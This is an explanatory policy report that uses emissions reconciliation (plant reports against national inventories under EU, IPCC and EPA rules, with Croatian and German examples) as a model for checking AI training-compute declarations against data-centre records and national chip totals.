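# Reconciling plant-level and national emissions counts as a model for consistent compute accounts

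## The counts that have to agree, for emissions and for computing

Many countries count their greenhouse gas emissions in two ways. Operators of power stations, steelworks and other large sites report what they emit each year, and a government office separately estimates emissions for the whole country from national statistics such as fuel use. The national figure covers much of what the operators report, so officials can compare the two and look for the reason wherever they differ. Accountants call this reconciliation. They compare two records of the same thing, allow for known differences in what each covers, and try to explain what remains.

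A limit on the computing used to train artificial intelligence (AI) would create a similar bookkeeping problem. Data-centre operators have meters and logs, AI developers know roughly what they spent on training, and a government could in principle total the computing equipment on its territory. No government yet combines these figures into one account. Emissions officials have worked with both plant-level and national counts for years, so their methods are a sensible place to look for a model.

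### Two counts of emissions

An *installation* is a single industrial site, such as a power station or steelworks, that reports its own emissions. In the European Union (EU), many installations belong to an *emissions trading system* (ETS), which requires them to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. Allowances cost money, so operators gain by underreporting, and the procedure includes several checks against this. Under *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation*, the European Commission's guidance for installations, the operator writes a monitoring plan that a public authority must approve. The operator normally has three months after the end of the year to write its emissions report and have an accredited verifier check it. The authority then makes spot checks, may inspect the site, and can correct the figure. If it receives no acceptable report, it makes its own conservative estimate.

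Operators can measure carbon dioxide (CO2) directly in the chimney, or they can calculate it from the fuel they burn. Here is the calculation for one coal-fired power station, with invented figures:

1,000,000 tonnes of coal × 25 GJ per tonne × 0.09 tonnes of CO2 per GJ × 0.99 = 2,227,500 tonnes of CO2

The first two numbers give the *activity data*, the quantity of whatever causes the emissions, which here is 25 million gigajoules (GJ) of coal. The 0.09 is the *emission factor*, the emissions per unit of activity. The 0.99 allows for the 1% of the carbon that does not burn.

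The other count is the *national inventory*, a country's yearly estimate of all its greenhouse gas emissions, arranged by source category (electricity generation, cement, livestock and so on). Its basic equation is almost the same. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that writes the guidelines for inventories, puts it as activity data times emission factor in its primer for compilers (IPCC (2008) also describes more elaborate methods for the categories that matter most). What changes is where the numbers come from. A compiler using the simplest method starts from national fuel statistics rather than from any one plant's coal deliveries, and applies a general factor to the lot. With invented figures again, for all the coal that power stations in a country burned in a year:

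250,000,000 GJ of coal × 0.092 tonnes of CO2 per GJ = 23,000,000 tonnes of CO2

Suppose that ten stations exactly like the one above burned all of that coal. Their reports add up to 22,275,000 tonnes. Dividing this by the inventory's figure for the same category gives the *coverage rate*, here about 97%. Both counts include every gigajoule, so the other 3% does not represent unreported emissions. The whole gap of 725,000 tonnes comes from the compiler's slightly higher emission factor and from the small correction for unburnt carbon, which only the stations made.

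Real gaps combine this kind of difference with sources that lie outside the reports. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run both counts. According to the EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*, the reporting programme generally covers only large suppliers and facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year, and it leaves out some sectors, such as agriculture. For 2023, more than 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported, covering roughly 85–90% of national emissions. That share is higher than plants alone would reach because it includes companies that sell fuels and other products whose emissions occur when customers use them. The part of a national total that no reporting site covers is the *residual*, which someone has to estimate. The gap that remains between two counts after every known cause is accounted for is the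 *unexplained difference*. Auditors care most about the unexplained difference, which is usually much smaller than the initial gap.

### Chips, training runs and three counts of computing

An *AI chip* is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A *data centre* is a building that houses computers with their power supply, cooling and network connections, and a large one for AI holds many thousands of these chips. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. In a *training run*, the chips repeatedly pass examples through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its output.

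The unit of account is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is a quantity, like a tonne, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, under a stated rule on what counts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They favour it as a regulatory measure partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and partly because outsiders can check hardware use without seeing the model. But it tracks a model's abilities only loosely, and as methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability.

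Ten thousand AI chips, each with a theoretical peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a *utilisation* (the share of that peak achieved in practice) of 40%, would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. That is roughly 7 million *chip-hours*, where a chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether busy or idle. These are round numbers for illustration, and they appear again below.

Three parties could each produce a count. The operator of a data centre can record how many chips it has, how long they were available and how much electricity they drew. Given a figure for utilisation, anyone with these records can roughly estimate how much computing took place, but it is much harder to tell which model it was for. A developer can make a *declaration*, its own statement of the compute used in a training run or over a period. A government could compile a national total covering all the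 AI chips in the country, including an estimate for those at sites that report nothing.

The data centre corresponds fairly well to the installation, and the national total to the inventory, but the developer's declaration has no equally close counterpart. A power company burns its coal at its own station, so one report describes both the site and the activity. A developer may rent chips from another company or split its work between several sites, and one data centre may serve dozens of developers. Declarations therefore don't correspond one to one with sites, and matching them to data-centre records takes an extra step that the emissions system mostly doesn't need.

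The rules on what counts can also make the figures differ, even when everyone reports honestly. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they later discard. They may leave out safety tests and failed experiments that yield only knowledge for the staff. All of this work uses chips, so a data centre that served only one developer would still log more computing than that developer declared for its models. Anyone reconciling the two figures would need to know how large a gap to expect.

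A limit on training compute needs these counts to agree because a developer's declaration does not prove compliance by itself. Suppose a treaty capped any single training run at 10^25 FLOP, and a developer declared a run of 6 × 10^24. At the speeds assumed above, that run would take about 4.2 million chip-hours. If the data centre's log showed 7 million for that customer, either the chips ran well below 40% utilisation, the developer also used them for other work, or the declaration was too low. An inspector could then ask the developer to explain the difference. But if the developer also trained a second, larger model that exceeded the cap, in a building that no authority had on its list, the declaration and the log would still match, and neither would show the breach. Only a national total that started from the supply of chips could show that some were unaccounted for.

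Erben and colleagues separate checking the amounts that developers declare from finding runs that they do not declare. For declared runs, they suggest comparing an estimate from hardware use with one from the model's size and data. For undeclared runs, their suggestions include keeping a register of large computing clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. They expect comprehensive verification to have limited feasibility without new legal frameworks or international agreements. That seems right, especially for undeclared runs, since a developer can move a run to whichever country keeps the worst records.

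### What the law requires now

The nearest thing to such a system in force is a threshold in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk". Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would cover too many older models. The EU amended the Act in 2026 without raising it, but the Commission can change it later.

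A developer may train as large a model as it likes, but if the model meets the threshold, the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure and notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider (the company that places the model on the market) at most two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will. A provider can know this early, since companies reserve the chips for a large training run in advance. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission learns of a model that meets the threshold and hasn't been reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

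The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU therefore has a version of only one of the three counts, the declaration. Articles 51 and 52 don't require data-centre operators to report chip-hours, and they don't set up a total for the Union. Adding up the notifications wouldn't produce one either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules apply to companies outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, so a notification may well describe computing that took place in Texas. Emissions inventories, by contrast, cover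 what is emitted within a territory, wherever the products are sold. Annex XIII of the Act (the law firm Mishcon de Reya hosts a copy) does provide a limited way to cross-check. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can judge the amount of computation from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training as well as from a count of operations.

As of December 2026, an international limit on training compute is still only a proposal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, which implies that the tools are not ready. In September the campaigner Andrea Miotti was still calling for governments to ban outright any AI far beyond human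 ability (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

### Consistency and accuracy

From here on, two counts are *consistent* if they agree with each other, although in the IPCC's guidelines and the EU's rules for installations "consistency" mainly means using the same method from year to year. A count is *accurate* when it is true. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) has a similar definition, in which an accurate estimate is not systematically above or below the real emissions, as far as anyone can judge.

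Two counts can easily agree and both be wrong. If a tonne of coal at the ten power stations really holds 26 GJ, but the operators and the national statisticians all use 25, every figure comes out about 4% too low, and comparing the two counts doesn't reveal the error. Accurate totals can also differ by millions of tonnes if one covers only large plants and the other covers all plants.

Agreement between counts is useful evidence only to the extent that the counts come from separate sources, and in emissions work they often do not. The IPCC's guidance, *Approaches to Data Collection* (Eggleston, Tiwari et al., 2019), allows compilers to take emissions data directly from installations and gives the EU's trading system as an example. The EPA likewise uses facility reports to improve the US inventory. This probably makes the inventories better, but it also means that plant-level and national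 counts match partly because they use some of the same numbers.

A compute account could easily have the same problem. If a developer calculates its declaration from the chip-hours on its data-centre bill, any error in the data centre's log will carry over into the declaration, and the two will still agree. Declarations can also be imprecise. The Commission's guidelines allow any estimate that the provider judges to be within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true amount was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

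## How plant reports are merged into a national emissions total

In the EU, an installation's emissions report is used to determine how many allowances its operator must surrender, and it wasn't designed for the national inventory. Before thousands of these reports can be used in a national total, someone has to check the figures, sort them into the inventory's categories and determine what they omit. The central step is a subtraction, which the IPCC's 2019 guidance covers along with the rest of this process.

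### The report and its verifier

The operator's monitoring plan sets out how it will measure its fuel and calculate its emissions, and the accredited verifier checks the yearly report against that plan and the underlying records. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the verifier to be independent of both the operator and the authorities that run the trading system. The verifier looks for errors and omissions in the data, and separately for breaches of the permit or the plan, such as reading the wrong meter, even if the total is right. If the operator has broken the EU's monitoring rules, the verifier must report this even when the authority approved the plan.

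The verifier aims for "reasonable assurance" that the report contains no material misstatement. The regulation defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An error is material if, alone or combined with others, it exceeds a set threshold, or if it could change how the authority treats the report. Measurement uncertainty within the permitted range doesn't count as an error. A verified figure can therefore still be somewhat wrong, and when a compiler adds up hundreds of these figures, the inaccuracies accumulate in the national total if they all run in the same direction.

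The verifier works under a contract with the company it checks, which is an obvious weakness in this arrangement. The regulation deals with part of the problem. Before taking the job, the verifier must assess the risks and decide how much time it needs, and the contract must let it charge for more time if the site is more complicated than expected. This gives it less reason to stop early because the fee has run out. It may still want to keep the client, and the main protection against that is the accreditation it needs to work at all.

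In the United States, by contrast, the EPA checks the reports itself, according to Annex 9 of its inventory for 1990–2022. Operators file electronically, and software tests every report, with some tests specific to the industry. If a figure looks wrong, the operator must either explain why it is right or correct it and file again. These tests treat every site alike and are good at finding accidental errors, but probably less so at finding false figures that look plausible.

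### Which site data a compiler can use

A verified plant report may still be useless for an inventory. Eggleston and colleagues point out in the IPCC's guidance that it may lack the detail the compiler needs to judge its quality. Many reporting programmes collect emissions figures without the fuel data behind them. A power station might correctly report 2,227,500 tonnes, but unless it also reports the 25 million GJ of coal it burned, the compiler can't tell which part of the national fuel statistics that figure already covers.

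The guidance therefore sets goals for site data under the same five headings that it uses for inventories:

| Goal | What it requires of site data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Properly metered fuel, standard sampling, and estimates at least as accurate as the inventory's own |
| Comparability | Methods at least as detailed as the inventory's, and the same industry categories |
| Consistency | The same units and measuring conditions across sites, and a series that holds together over time |
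| Transparency | Fuel, emission factors and emissions stated separately for each source, with any unusual method explained |
| Completeness | Every source on the site, or a list of those left out, and as much of the industry as possible |

A tonne of wet coal contains less energy than a tonne of dry coal, so the coal tonnages that two plants report may not be comparable.

The guidance also includes a sample decision tree. The compiler first checks whether the site data meet the quality requirements. If they don't, some of the data still might. For example, if the emissions figures are doubtful but the laboratory tests of the coal are sound, the compiler can use the tests to improve the national emission factor. If nothing is usable, the compiler goes back to the operators and tries to improve the reports.

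When the plant data are good enough, the compiler checks whether they cover the whole industry and match the national statistics. If so, the reported emissions can replace the inventory's old estimate. More often, the reporting plants make up only part of the industry. The compiler can then use their figures for that part and estimate the rest, provided it is clear which part the plants represent.

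Full coverage is hard to get, and harder for a broad category such as all manufacturing than for a narrow one such as iron and steel.

The guidance also warns compilers not to assume that site data are better. Operators may measure their fuel badly, or they may multiply it by the same international default factor that the compiler would have used, in which case the report adds no information about the carbon in that particular fuel. If a whole industry uses similar methods that ignore differences between sites, the errors can all run in the same direction. Using site data is optional, and sometimes a better national fuel survey would improve the inventory as much for less money.

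### The equations

One site can belong in several parts of an inventory. A pulp and paper mill burns fuel, may release gases from its industrial processes and often treats its own wastewater, and the inventory files these under energy, industry and waste. Equation 2.1 in the IPCC's guidance adds up the sources at a site:

site total = fuel burning + leaks and vents + industrial processes + other sources

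The compiler has to take this sum apart again, which is why the operator needs to report each source separately.

Equation 2.2 takes only an emission factor from the sites and leaves the national activity data as they are:

emissions = national activity data × emission factor from site reports

The compiler applies it to one industry at a time and to each source within it, such as the burning of coal.

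Equation 2.3 goes further and uses the reported emissions themselves. It takes everything the sites reported and adds an estimate for the activity that no site reported. With simpler symbols than the IPCC's:

E = R + (N − S) × EF

Here E is the industry's emissions from one source, R is the emissions the sites reported, N is the national activity data, S is the part of N that the sites reported, and EF is the emission factor. The bracket is the residual in units of fuel, and multiplying it by EF converts it to tonnes of CO2. Equation 2.4 then adds the results for all the industry's sources.

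Suppose that national statistics show an industry burning 100 million GJ of coal in a year. The sites that report burned 80 million GJ and emitted 7.2 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.09 tonnes per GJ. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Unreported coal: 100 − 80 = 20 million GJ

Estimated emissions from it: 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 million tonnes

Industry total: 7.2 + 1.8 = 9.0 million tonnes

A compiler who forgot to subtract the 80 would count the reporting sites' coal twice and get 7.2 + 100 × 0.09 = 16.2 million tonnes, which is 80% too high.

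Equation 2.2 also gives the correct answer of 9.0, since 100 × 0.09 = 9.0. The two equations always agree when EF is the reporting sites' own average, however many sites report. They differ only if the compiler has a reason to use another factor for the residual. If the small sites burned poorer coal, at 0.10 tonnes per GJ, the residual would be 2.0 million tonnes and the total 9.2.

The total depends on national statistics for the amount of coal and on the sites' reports for the CO2 per gigajoule, so the damage from a false report depends on which figure it falsifies. Suppose the sites hide 10 million GJ of coal, and report 70 million GJ and 6.3 million tonnes of CO2. The missing coal is counted in the residual, which grows to 30 million GJ, and the total is still 9.0 million tonnes. But if they report all of their coal and only 7.0 million tonnes of CO2, the emission factor drops to 0.0875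 tonnes per GJ. The compiler applies that factor to the residual as well and gets 8.75 million tonnes, which is 0.25 million too low, although the sites hid only 0.2 million.

The first result, where the hidden coal reappears, is attractive to anyone who wants to apply the method to unreported computing. It only works if the national figure comes from a separate source, such as the coal suppliers. If the sites give the same false number to the statistical office, the hidden coal is missing from both counts. N then falls to 90, S is 70, the residual stays at 20, and the total comes out at 8.1.

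In their IPCC guidance, Eggleston and colleagues recommend that the reporting programme and the statistical office agree on common requirements, partly so that companies can report once instead of twice. This saves everyone work and makes it much easier to subtract plant-reported figures from national statistics, but it also removes a chance to catch a company that gives the two offices different figures.

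### Where the subtraction goes wrong

Equation 2.3 assumes that S is part of N. In practice, someone has to ensure this, and several common features of reporting programmes make it difficult.

Most programmes set a reporting threshold because collecting reports from every small emitter, such as a bakery with a gas oven, would cost too much. The American threshold is 25,000 tonnes a year, but in some industries, including cement and aluminium, new sites have to report however little they emit. Any site can stop reporting after five years below 25,000 tonnes or three years below 15,000, according to the EPA's annex. When a site stops reporting, its fuel is counted in the residual instead, so the national total need not change. The sum of the plant reports alone would show a fall in emissions that did not happen.

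Because of reporting thresholds, the residual also consists mostly of small sites. These may have older boilers or burn different fuel, so an emission factor taken from the large sites may not be accurate for them.

Even a site that reports may leave out its smallest sources, such as an emergency generator or a few diesel vehicles. The IPCC's guidance allows a programme to exempt these up to a limit, for example 1% of a site's CO2 from burning fuel. The limit should never exceed the uncertainty in the estimate, and operators should list what they omit. The compiler still has to estimate these sources for the national total, but if the national statistics include their fuel, it will already be in the residual.

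Mismatched industry codes can make the inventory count emissions twice. Statistical offices give every business a code from a standard list, and the reporting programme needs to use the same one. Suppose a factory burned 5 million GJ of coal, and the programme files it under paper while the statistical office files it under chemicals. The compiler has full coverage for paper, so it takes those emissions straight from the plant reports. Few reports cover chemicals, so there the compiler uses the national fuel figure. Both industries then include the factory, and at 0.09 tonnes per GJ the inventory counts 450,000 tonnes twice. The error is hard to notice because each industry's figure looks fine on its own. The guidance suggests that the offices involved form a working group to agree on codes, units, reporting periods and the energy content of fuels before anyone starts subtracting.

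Companies may also regard their fuel use or output as a trade secret. Adding sites together usually hides the individual figures, but if an industry has only two plants, each owner can subtract its own figure from the published total to learn the other's. The EPA therefore worked with industry to draw up criteria for hiding the underlying figures, and it publishes totals based on confidential reports only if they meet those criteria. Outsiders can't see the individual figures, so for some categories they can't repeat the agency's calculation.

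The US inventory goes back to 1990, but most American sites started collecting data for their reports in 2010 and the rest in 2011. If a compiler used a factor of 0.092 through 2009 and the sites' factor of 0.09 from 2010, emissions would appear to drop by about 2% in 2010 because of the change in method. To avoid this, the EPA recalculates the earlier years when it brings site data into a category. The recalculation involves some guesswork, because a factor measured in 2010 may be wrong for the equipment used in 1995. Some sudden changes are real, such as when an industry adopts a new technology, and the IPCC asks compilers to keep those and explain them.

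### How the United States used its reports

About 8,000 American plants and suppliers, in 41 industrial categories, file emissions reports. Together they cover 85–90% of national emissions, but adding up their reports and an estimate for the rest would not give the national total, because a gas supplier and a factory that burns its gas may both report the same carbon.

The EPA instead decided category by category what to take from the reports. Its annex lists the uses, and these examples show the range:

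| Inventory category | What the EPA took from site reports |
|---|---|
| Lime production | Emissions |
| Glass production | Activity data |
| Underground coal mines | Emissions, and a check on the estimate |
| Natural gas systems | Emission factors, activity data, and a check on the estimate |
| Petroleum systems | Emissions, emission factors, activity data, and a check on the estimate |
| Lead production | A check on the estimate only |

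According to the annex, plant reports may not be suitable for checking an estimate if they are its main source, and another dataset may do better. Lead is the clearest example of an independent check in the table, because the compilers made their estimate without the reports and could then compare the two.

Electricity generation doesn't appear in the annex, even though power stations report to the programme. For industrial fuel use, the reports mainly add detail. The national fuel statistics give a total for all of industry, and the EPA could use the reports to divide that total between refineries, metals, chemicals and so on. The inventory alone couldn't provide this breakdown or show which sites emit the most.

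### The state of the two American counts

Both counts are now at risk. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 source categories (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026) and suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034 (EPA, *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*). While considering the proposal, the agency moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to October 2026 and said it would settle the matter by then (E&E News, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Environmental groups sued over the delay in April (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026).

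The EPA had not made a final decision by 8 October, when it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. Five days later, it said in a notice that it was still reassessing the programme (EPA, 2026). Operators are therefore still legally required to report, but none has yet had to file for 2025.

Publication has stalled as well. In July 2026, EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) gave 2023 as the last year with publicly available data. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, obtained the 2024 reports through a freedom-of-information request and put them online. Industry reported releasing 2.69 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year, according to the group's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*.

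The EPA finished the 2025 edition of the national inventory but didn't release it, and the Environmental Defense Fund, another campaign group, had to obtain it by the same kind of request. The group's David Lyon wrote in *The University of Maryland steps up* (April 2026) that the agency appeared not to have started on the next edition. The United States has also announced that in February 2027 it will leave the UN climate convention, which requires the inventory.

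The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability published a substitute for the official inventory on 15 April 2026, the day the official one was due. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), in *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, put 2024 emissions at 6.2 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts other gases by their warming effect) before subtracting what forests and land absorb. They designed it to be comparable with the EPA's earlier inventories and state that it is not official. The 2.69 billion tonnes that industry reported is about 43% of their total. The much higher coverage that the EPA quotes depends on including fuel suppliers.

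The Maryland inventory is also the best evidence of what a country loses when plant reports stop. The total is hardly affected, because about 74% of it was CO2 from burning fossil fuels, which the Center for Global Sustainability could estimate by the EPA's old methods. The smaller categories are affected more. The team had no 2024 site reports for underground coal mines or the underground storage of CO2, so it used stand-ins based on 2023. For waste incineration it switched to other federal data, and it notes that dividing industrial fuel emissions between industries now requires another source. One missing year probably does little harm, but a stand-in based on 2023 will become steadily less accurate as mines open, close or install equipment to capture their methane.

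The public also loses the names of the companies responsible for emissions. EDGI used the 2023 reports to calculate that ten parent companies accounted for 23.3% of direct emissions, a figure that cannot be calculated from national fuel data.

If the national count stopped and the plant reports continued, the large emitters would still be visible, but without N in Equation 2.3, nobody could calculate the residual or tell whether a fall in reported emissions meant less pollution or fewer reports. Other users would also lose data they rely on. Maine had used federal data for its own climate accounts, and Bangor Daily News (2026) reported in June that the state's latest report was late, although officials still expected to publish it by December. The EPA had also failed to renew a tool that states use to estimate their emissions. The Maryland researchers helped to fill the gap and are updating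 the tool.

A university could produce a substitute for the inventory because most of the national fuel statistics behind it were still available. Replacing the plant reports would be much harder because their measurements come from the operators' sites, and only the government can require operators to provide them.

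## Why plant reports and national inventories differ

Every EU country has to compare its two emissions counts once a year and send the result to the European Commission. The comparison is done by category, so it shows where the counts differ as well as by how much. Some gaps are expected because the counts cover different things. Others come from mistakes, which can partly cancel out when the categories are added together and make the overall gap look smaller than it should.

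### The yearly check

Annex V of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999* (2018) requires each country to assign the verified emissions of its installations to the inventory's source categories, exactly or by estimate. The country then divides the verified emissions in each category by the inventory's figure to get the coverage rate. "Where relevant", it must also report the results of checking whether the two sets of figures are consistent. The figures are for the year before last, so the 2026 submissions cover 2024.

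Article 14 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1208* (2020) prescribes a table for comparing inventory emissions with verified plant emissions. Each row covers an inventory category, such as cement production, and the columns give both figures, their ratio and a comment. A country can enter a code instead of a number if the activity doesn't occur, if the emissions are in another row, if the figure is confidential, or if verified emissions make up less than 5% of the category.

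Article 14 sets no threshold above which a country has to explain a gap, although the same regulation sets thresholds for two similar comparisons. Countries generally have to itemise and explain differences of more than 5% between two sets of air pollution totals, and of more than 2% between the fossil fuel consumption in the inventory and in the energy statistics. In both comparisons the two figures should be equal, but the right coverage rate varies by category. It may be 30% for a category full of small boilers and 100% for cement. A threshold would work only if somebody first worked out what rate to expect, which the regulation doesn't require.

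The EU also does not prescribe how to assign a plant's emissions to a category. Graichen, Jörß and colleagues (2022), in *Datenkonzepte im EU-Emissionshandel*, a handbook for Germany's environment agency, write that countries presumably use their own judgement, and that the EU adds up the results without harmonising them. Until 2020, Germany's emissions trading authority relied on the categories that operators named in their reports. It now also considers what each fuel or material was used for. The same emissions from the same plants can therefore result in different tables. Outside experts still use these tables every year to review the inventories. They also compare coverage rates between countries, which Graichen and colleagues call difficult and prone to error.

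The two counts also meet in a calculation with legal consequences. The EU gives each country an annual limit on its emissions outside the trading system, such as those from cars, farms and home heating. Nobody measures these as a group. The country finds them by subtraction:

emissions outside the trading system = inventory total − verified emissions − CO2 from domestic flights

Any inconsistency between the two counts ends up in this remainder.

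### Croatia's figures for 2024

Croatia's environment ministry included its completed table in the *Annexes to the National Inventory Report* (2026). Verified emissions made up 29% of the country's CO2, but the percentage for individual categories ranges from zero to almost 1,000%. These are some of the rows, in kilotonnes (thousands of tonnes) of CO2. The figures for nitric acid are in CO2 equivalent because making the acid releases nitrous oxide.

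| Category | Inventory | Verified plant reports | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public electricity and heat | 2,177.34 | 2,233.92 | 102.60% |
| Petroleum refining | 703.83 | 663.74 | 94.30% |
| Mineral products, total | 1,125.59 | 1,268.30 | 112.68% |
| – Cement | 994.57 | 994.57 | 100.00% |
| – Lime | 96.08 | 108.96 | 113.40% |
| – Glass | 22.05 | 22.05 | 100.00% |
| – Other uses of carbonates | 12.88 | none | – |
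| Nitric acid | 13.34 | 131.03 | 982.14% |

The cement and glass figures match to the last digit, probably because the compilers took them from the plant reports. The ministry left no comments on the other rows, but simple arithmetic explains some of the differences.

The plant reports list 12.88 kilotonnes more for lime than the inventory does. The inventory lists exactly that amount under other uses of carbonates, where the plant reports list nothing. Both counts almost certainly include the same emissions under different headings.

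Croatia's total for mineral products looks like a spreadsheet error. The table shows 1,268.30 kilotonnes, but the verified figures for cement, lime and glass add up to 1,125.58, which agrees with the inventory. The extra 142.7 kilotonnes equals the verified emissions from nitric acid (131.03) and steel production (11.68) combined, so somebody probably included those rows by mistake. The error doesn't affect Croatia's total for all verified emissions.

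The gap for nitric acid is harder to explain. If the verified 131.03 kilotonnes is all nitrous oxide, one of the two counts is wrong by a factor of nearly ten. The missing amount can't be listed under another industrial process, because the inventory has only 30.84 kilotonnes of nitrous oxide for all industrial processes. But the verified figure may include CO2 from making ammonia, the raw material for nitric acid. The trading system has covered ammonia since 2013, and Croatia's inventory has 128.27 kilotonnes for it, yet the table shows no verified emissions from ammonia. For the two products together, the inventory has 141.61 kilotonnes and the plant reports have 131.03, a much more ordinary coverage rate of 93%.

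By the subtraction above, Croatia's emissions outside the trading system were 19,753 kilotonnes. A plant inside the system should add nothing to this remainder. If the nitric acid row really is all nitrous oxide, it adds 13.34 − 131.03 = −117.69 kilotonnes, making the remainder about 0.6% too low, whichever of the two figures is wrong. If ammonia accounts for the difference, most of this error disappears.

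A one-line comment could have settled the matter. The ministry explains other gaps in the same document. Next to a gap in its nitrogen oxide figures, for example, it admits an error and promises to correct it in the next submission.

Austria has fewer such unexplained differences because it uses the plant reports as a source for its inventory. According to *Austria's Annual Greenhouse Gas Inventory 1990–2024* (Anderl, Buchmayr and colleagues, 2026), the two therefore generally agree, except for part of the CO2 from the country's ammonia plant, which the inventory records as recovered. In such a system, a coverage rate of 100% mostly shows that the compilers copied the figures correctly.

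### German power stations, fuel by fuel

Germany's inventory relies much less on plant reports, so comparing the two counts there is more informative. In 2011 the German environment agency and its partners started a project called DENK, which compared the counts for 2005 to 2009. They presented the results that September to experts from nine countries. *International Workshop Comparing ETS and NIR Monitoring Data* (Handke and Degel, 2014) summarises the discussion ("NIR" stands for national inventory report).

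One part of the project covered power stations and heating plants that supply the public. The researchers first had to decide which installations belonged in this category. They looked at the activity for which the trading system had registered each plant, at its industry code and at the wording of its description. This left some doubt, partly because operators were using both an old and a new version of the industry codes. The researchers then matched the fuels in the plant reports to those in the inventory. The results for 2009, in kilotonnes of CO2, were:

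| Fuel | Plant reports | Inventory | Coverage rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lignite (brown coal) | 152,613 | 154,480 | 99% | −1,866 |
| Hard coal | 99,996 | 93,471 | 107% | +6,525 |
| Natural gas | 46,919 | 37,141 | 126% | +9,779 |
| Heavy heating oil | 2,008 | 1,605 | 125% | +403 |
| Blast-furnace and converter gas | 1,846 | 3,300 | 56% | −1,455 |
| Lignite dust and fluidised-bed coal | 1,354 | 762 | 178% | +591 |
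| Light heating oil | 1,119 | 1,107 | 101% | +12 |
| Petroleum coke | 704 | 739 | 95% | −35 |

The plant reports total 306.6 million tonnes and the inventory figures total 292.6 million, so the coverage rate for these eight fuels is 105% and the net gap is 14.0 million tonnes. But the plant reports are higher for five fuels, by 17.3 million tonnes in all, and lower for the other three, by 3.4 million. The absolute gaps total 20.7 million tonnes, almost 50% more than the net gap.

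A plant-by-plant comparison would probably produce a larger sum, and could not produce a smaller one, because a surplus at one gas-fired plant may offset a shortfall at another. Some of the 20.7 million tonnes, however, reflects only how fuels are classified. The plants reported more lignite dust and less raw lignite than the inventory did, perhaps because operators and statisticians define the two products differently. If all the lignite goes into one row, its coverage rate is 99% and the sum of the gaps falls to 19.5 million tonnes.

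Handke and Degel give an overall coverage rate of 102%, but their published rows give 105%. They don't explain the difference, and rounding can't account for it. This is a guess, but the most likely explanation is that the category includes fuels missing from the table. About 8 million tonnes of inventory emissions with no counterpart in the plant reports would bring the rate down to 102%. Household waste is a good candidate, because many incinerators sell electricity and heat, and the trading system did not cover municipal waste incinerators.

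The researchers took the 102% to mean that nearly all public power stations were in the trading system and that the inventory was almost complete. They were probably right, but the figure is weak evidence. They also suspected that their list still included industrial power stations that belonged elsewhere. Emissions from those plants could make up for public plants missing from the list, so the total could be close to 100% even if the list was wrong. The 99% for raw lignite is more convincing because large power stations near the mines burn most of it, which leaves fewer plants to misclassify.

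The project's results for cement were similar, with coverage of 99% for emissions from fuel and 101% for those from limestone. Yet coverage for hard coal was low, and the researchers could not say why. Because the total for fuel was so close to 100%, coverage for some other fuel must have been too high.

### Sources that only one count includes

The easiest gaps to understand come from small sites. Plant reports covered only about 50% of the fuel burned by German ceramics makers, because many small works fall outside the emissions trading system. A boiler, for example, generally has to exceed 20 megawatts to be included. Inventory compilers expect this kind of gap and fill it by estimating the remainder.

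The ceramics industry also had a gap in the opposite direction. The coverage rate was 140% for process emissions, the CO2 that clay itself releases when fired. The inventory counted these emissions only for bricks and calculated them from the quantity produced, while the plant reports calculated them from raw materials and covered other ceramics too. The surplus therefore suggested that the inventory might be incomplete, and the researchers recommended looking into the missing products. If they had combined fuel and process emissions, the 50% rate for fuel and the 140% rate for process emissions would have partly cancelled, and the two sources would have seemed to agree more closely than they did.

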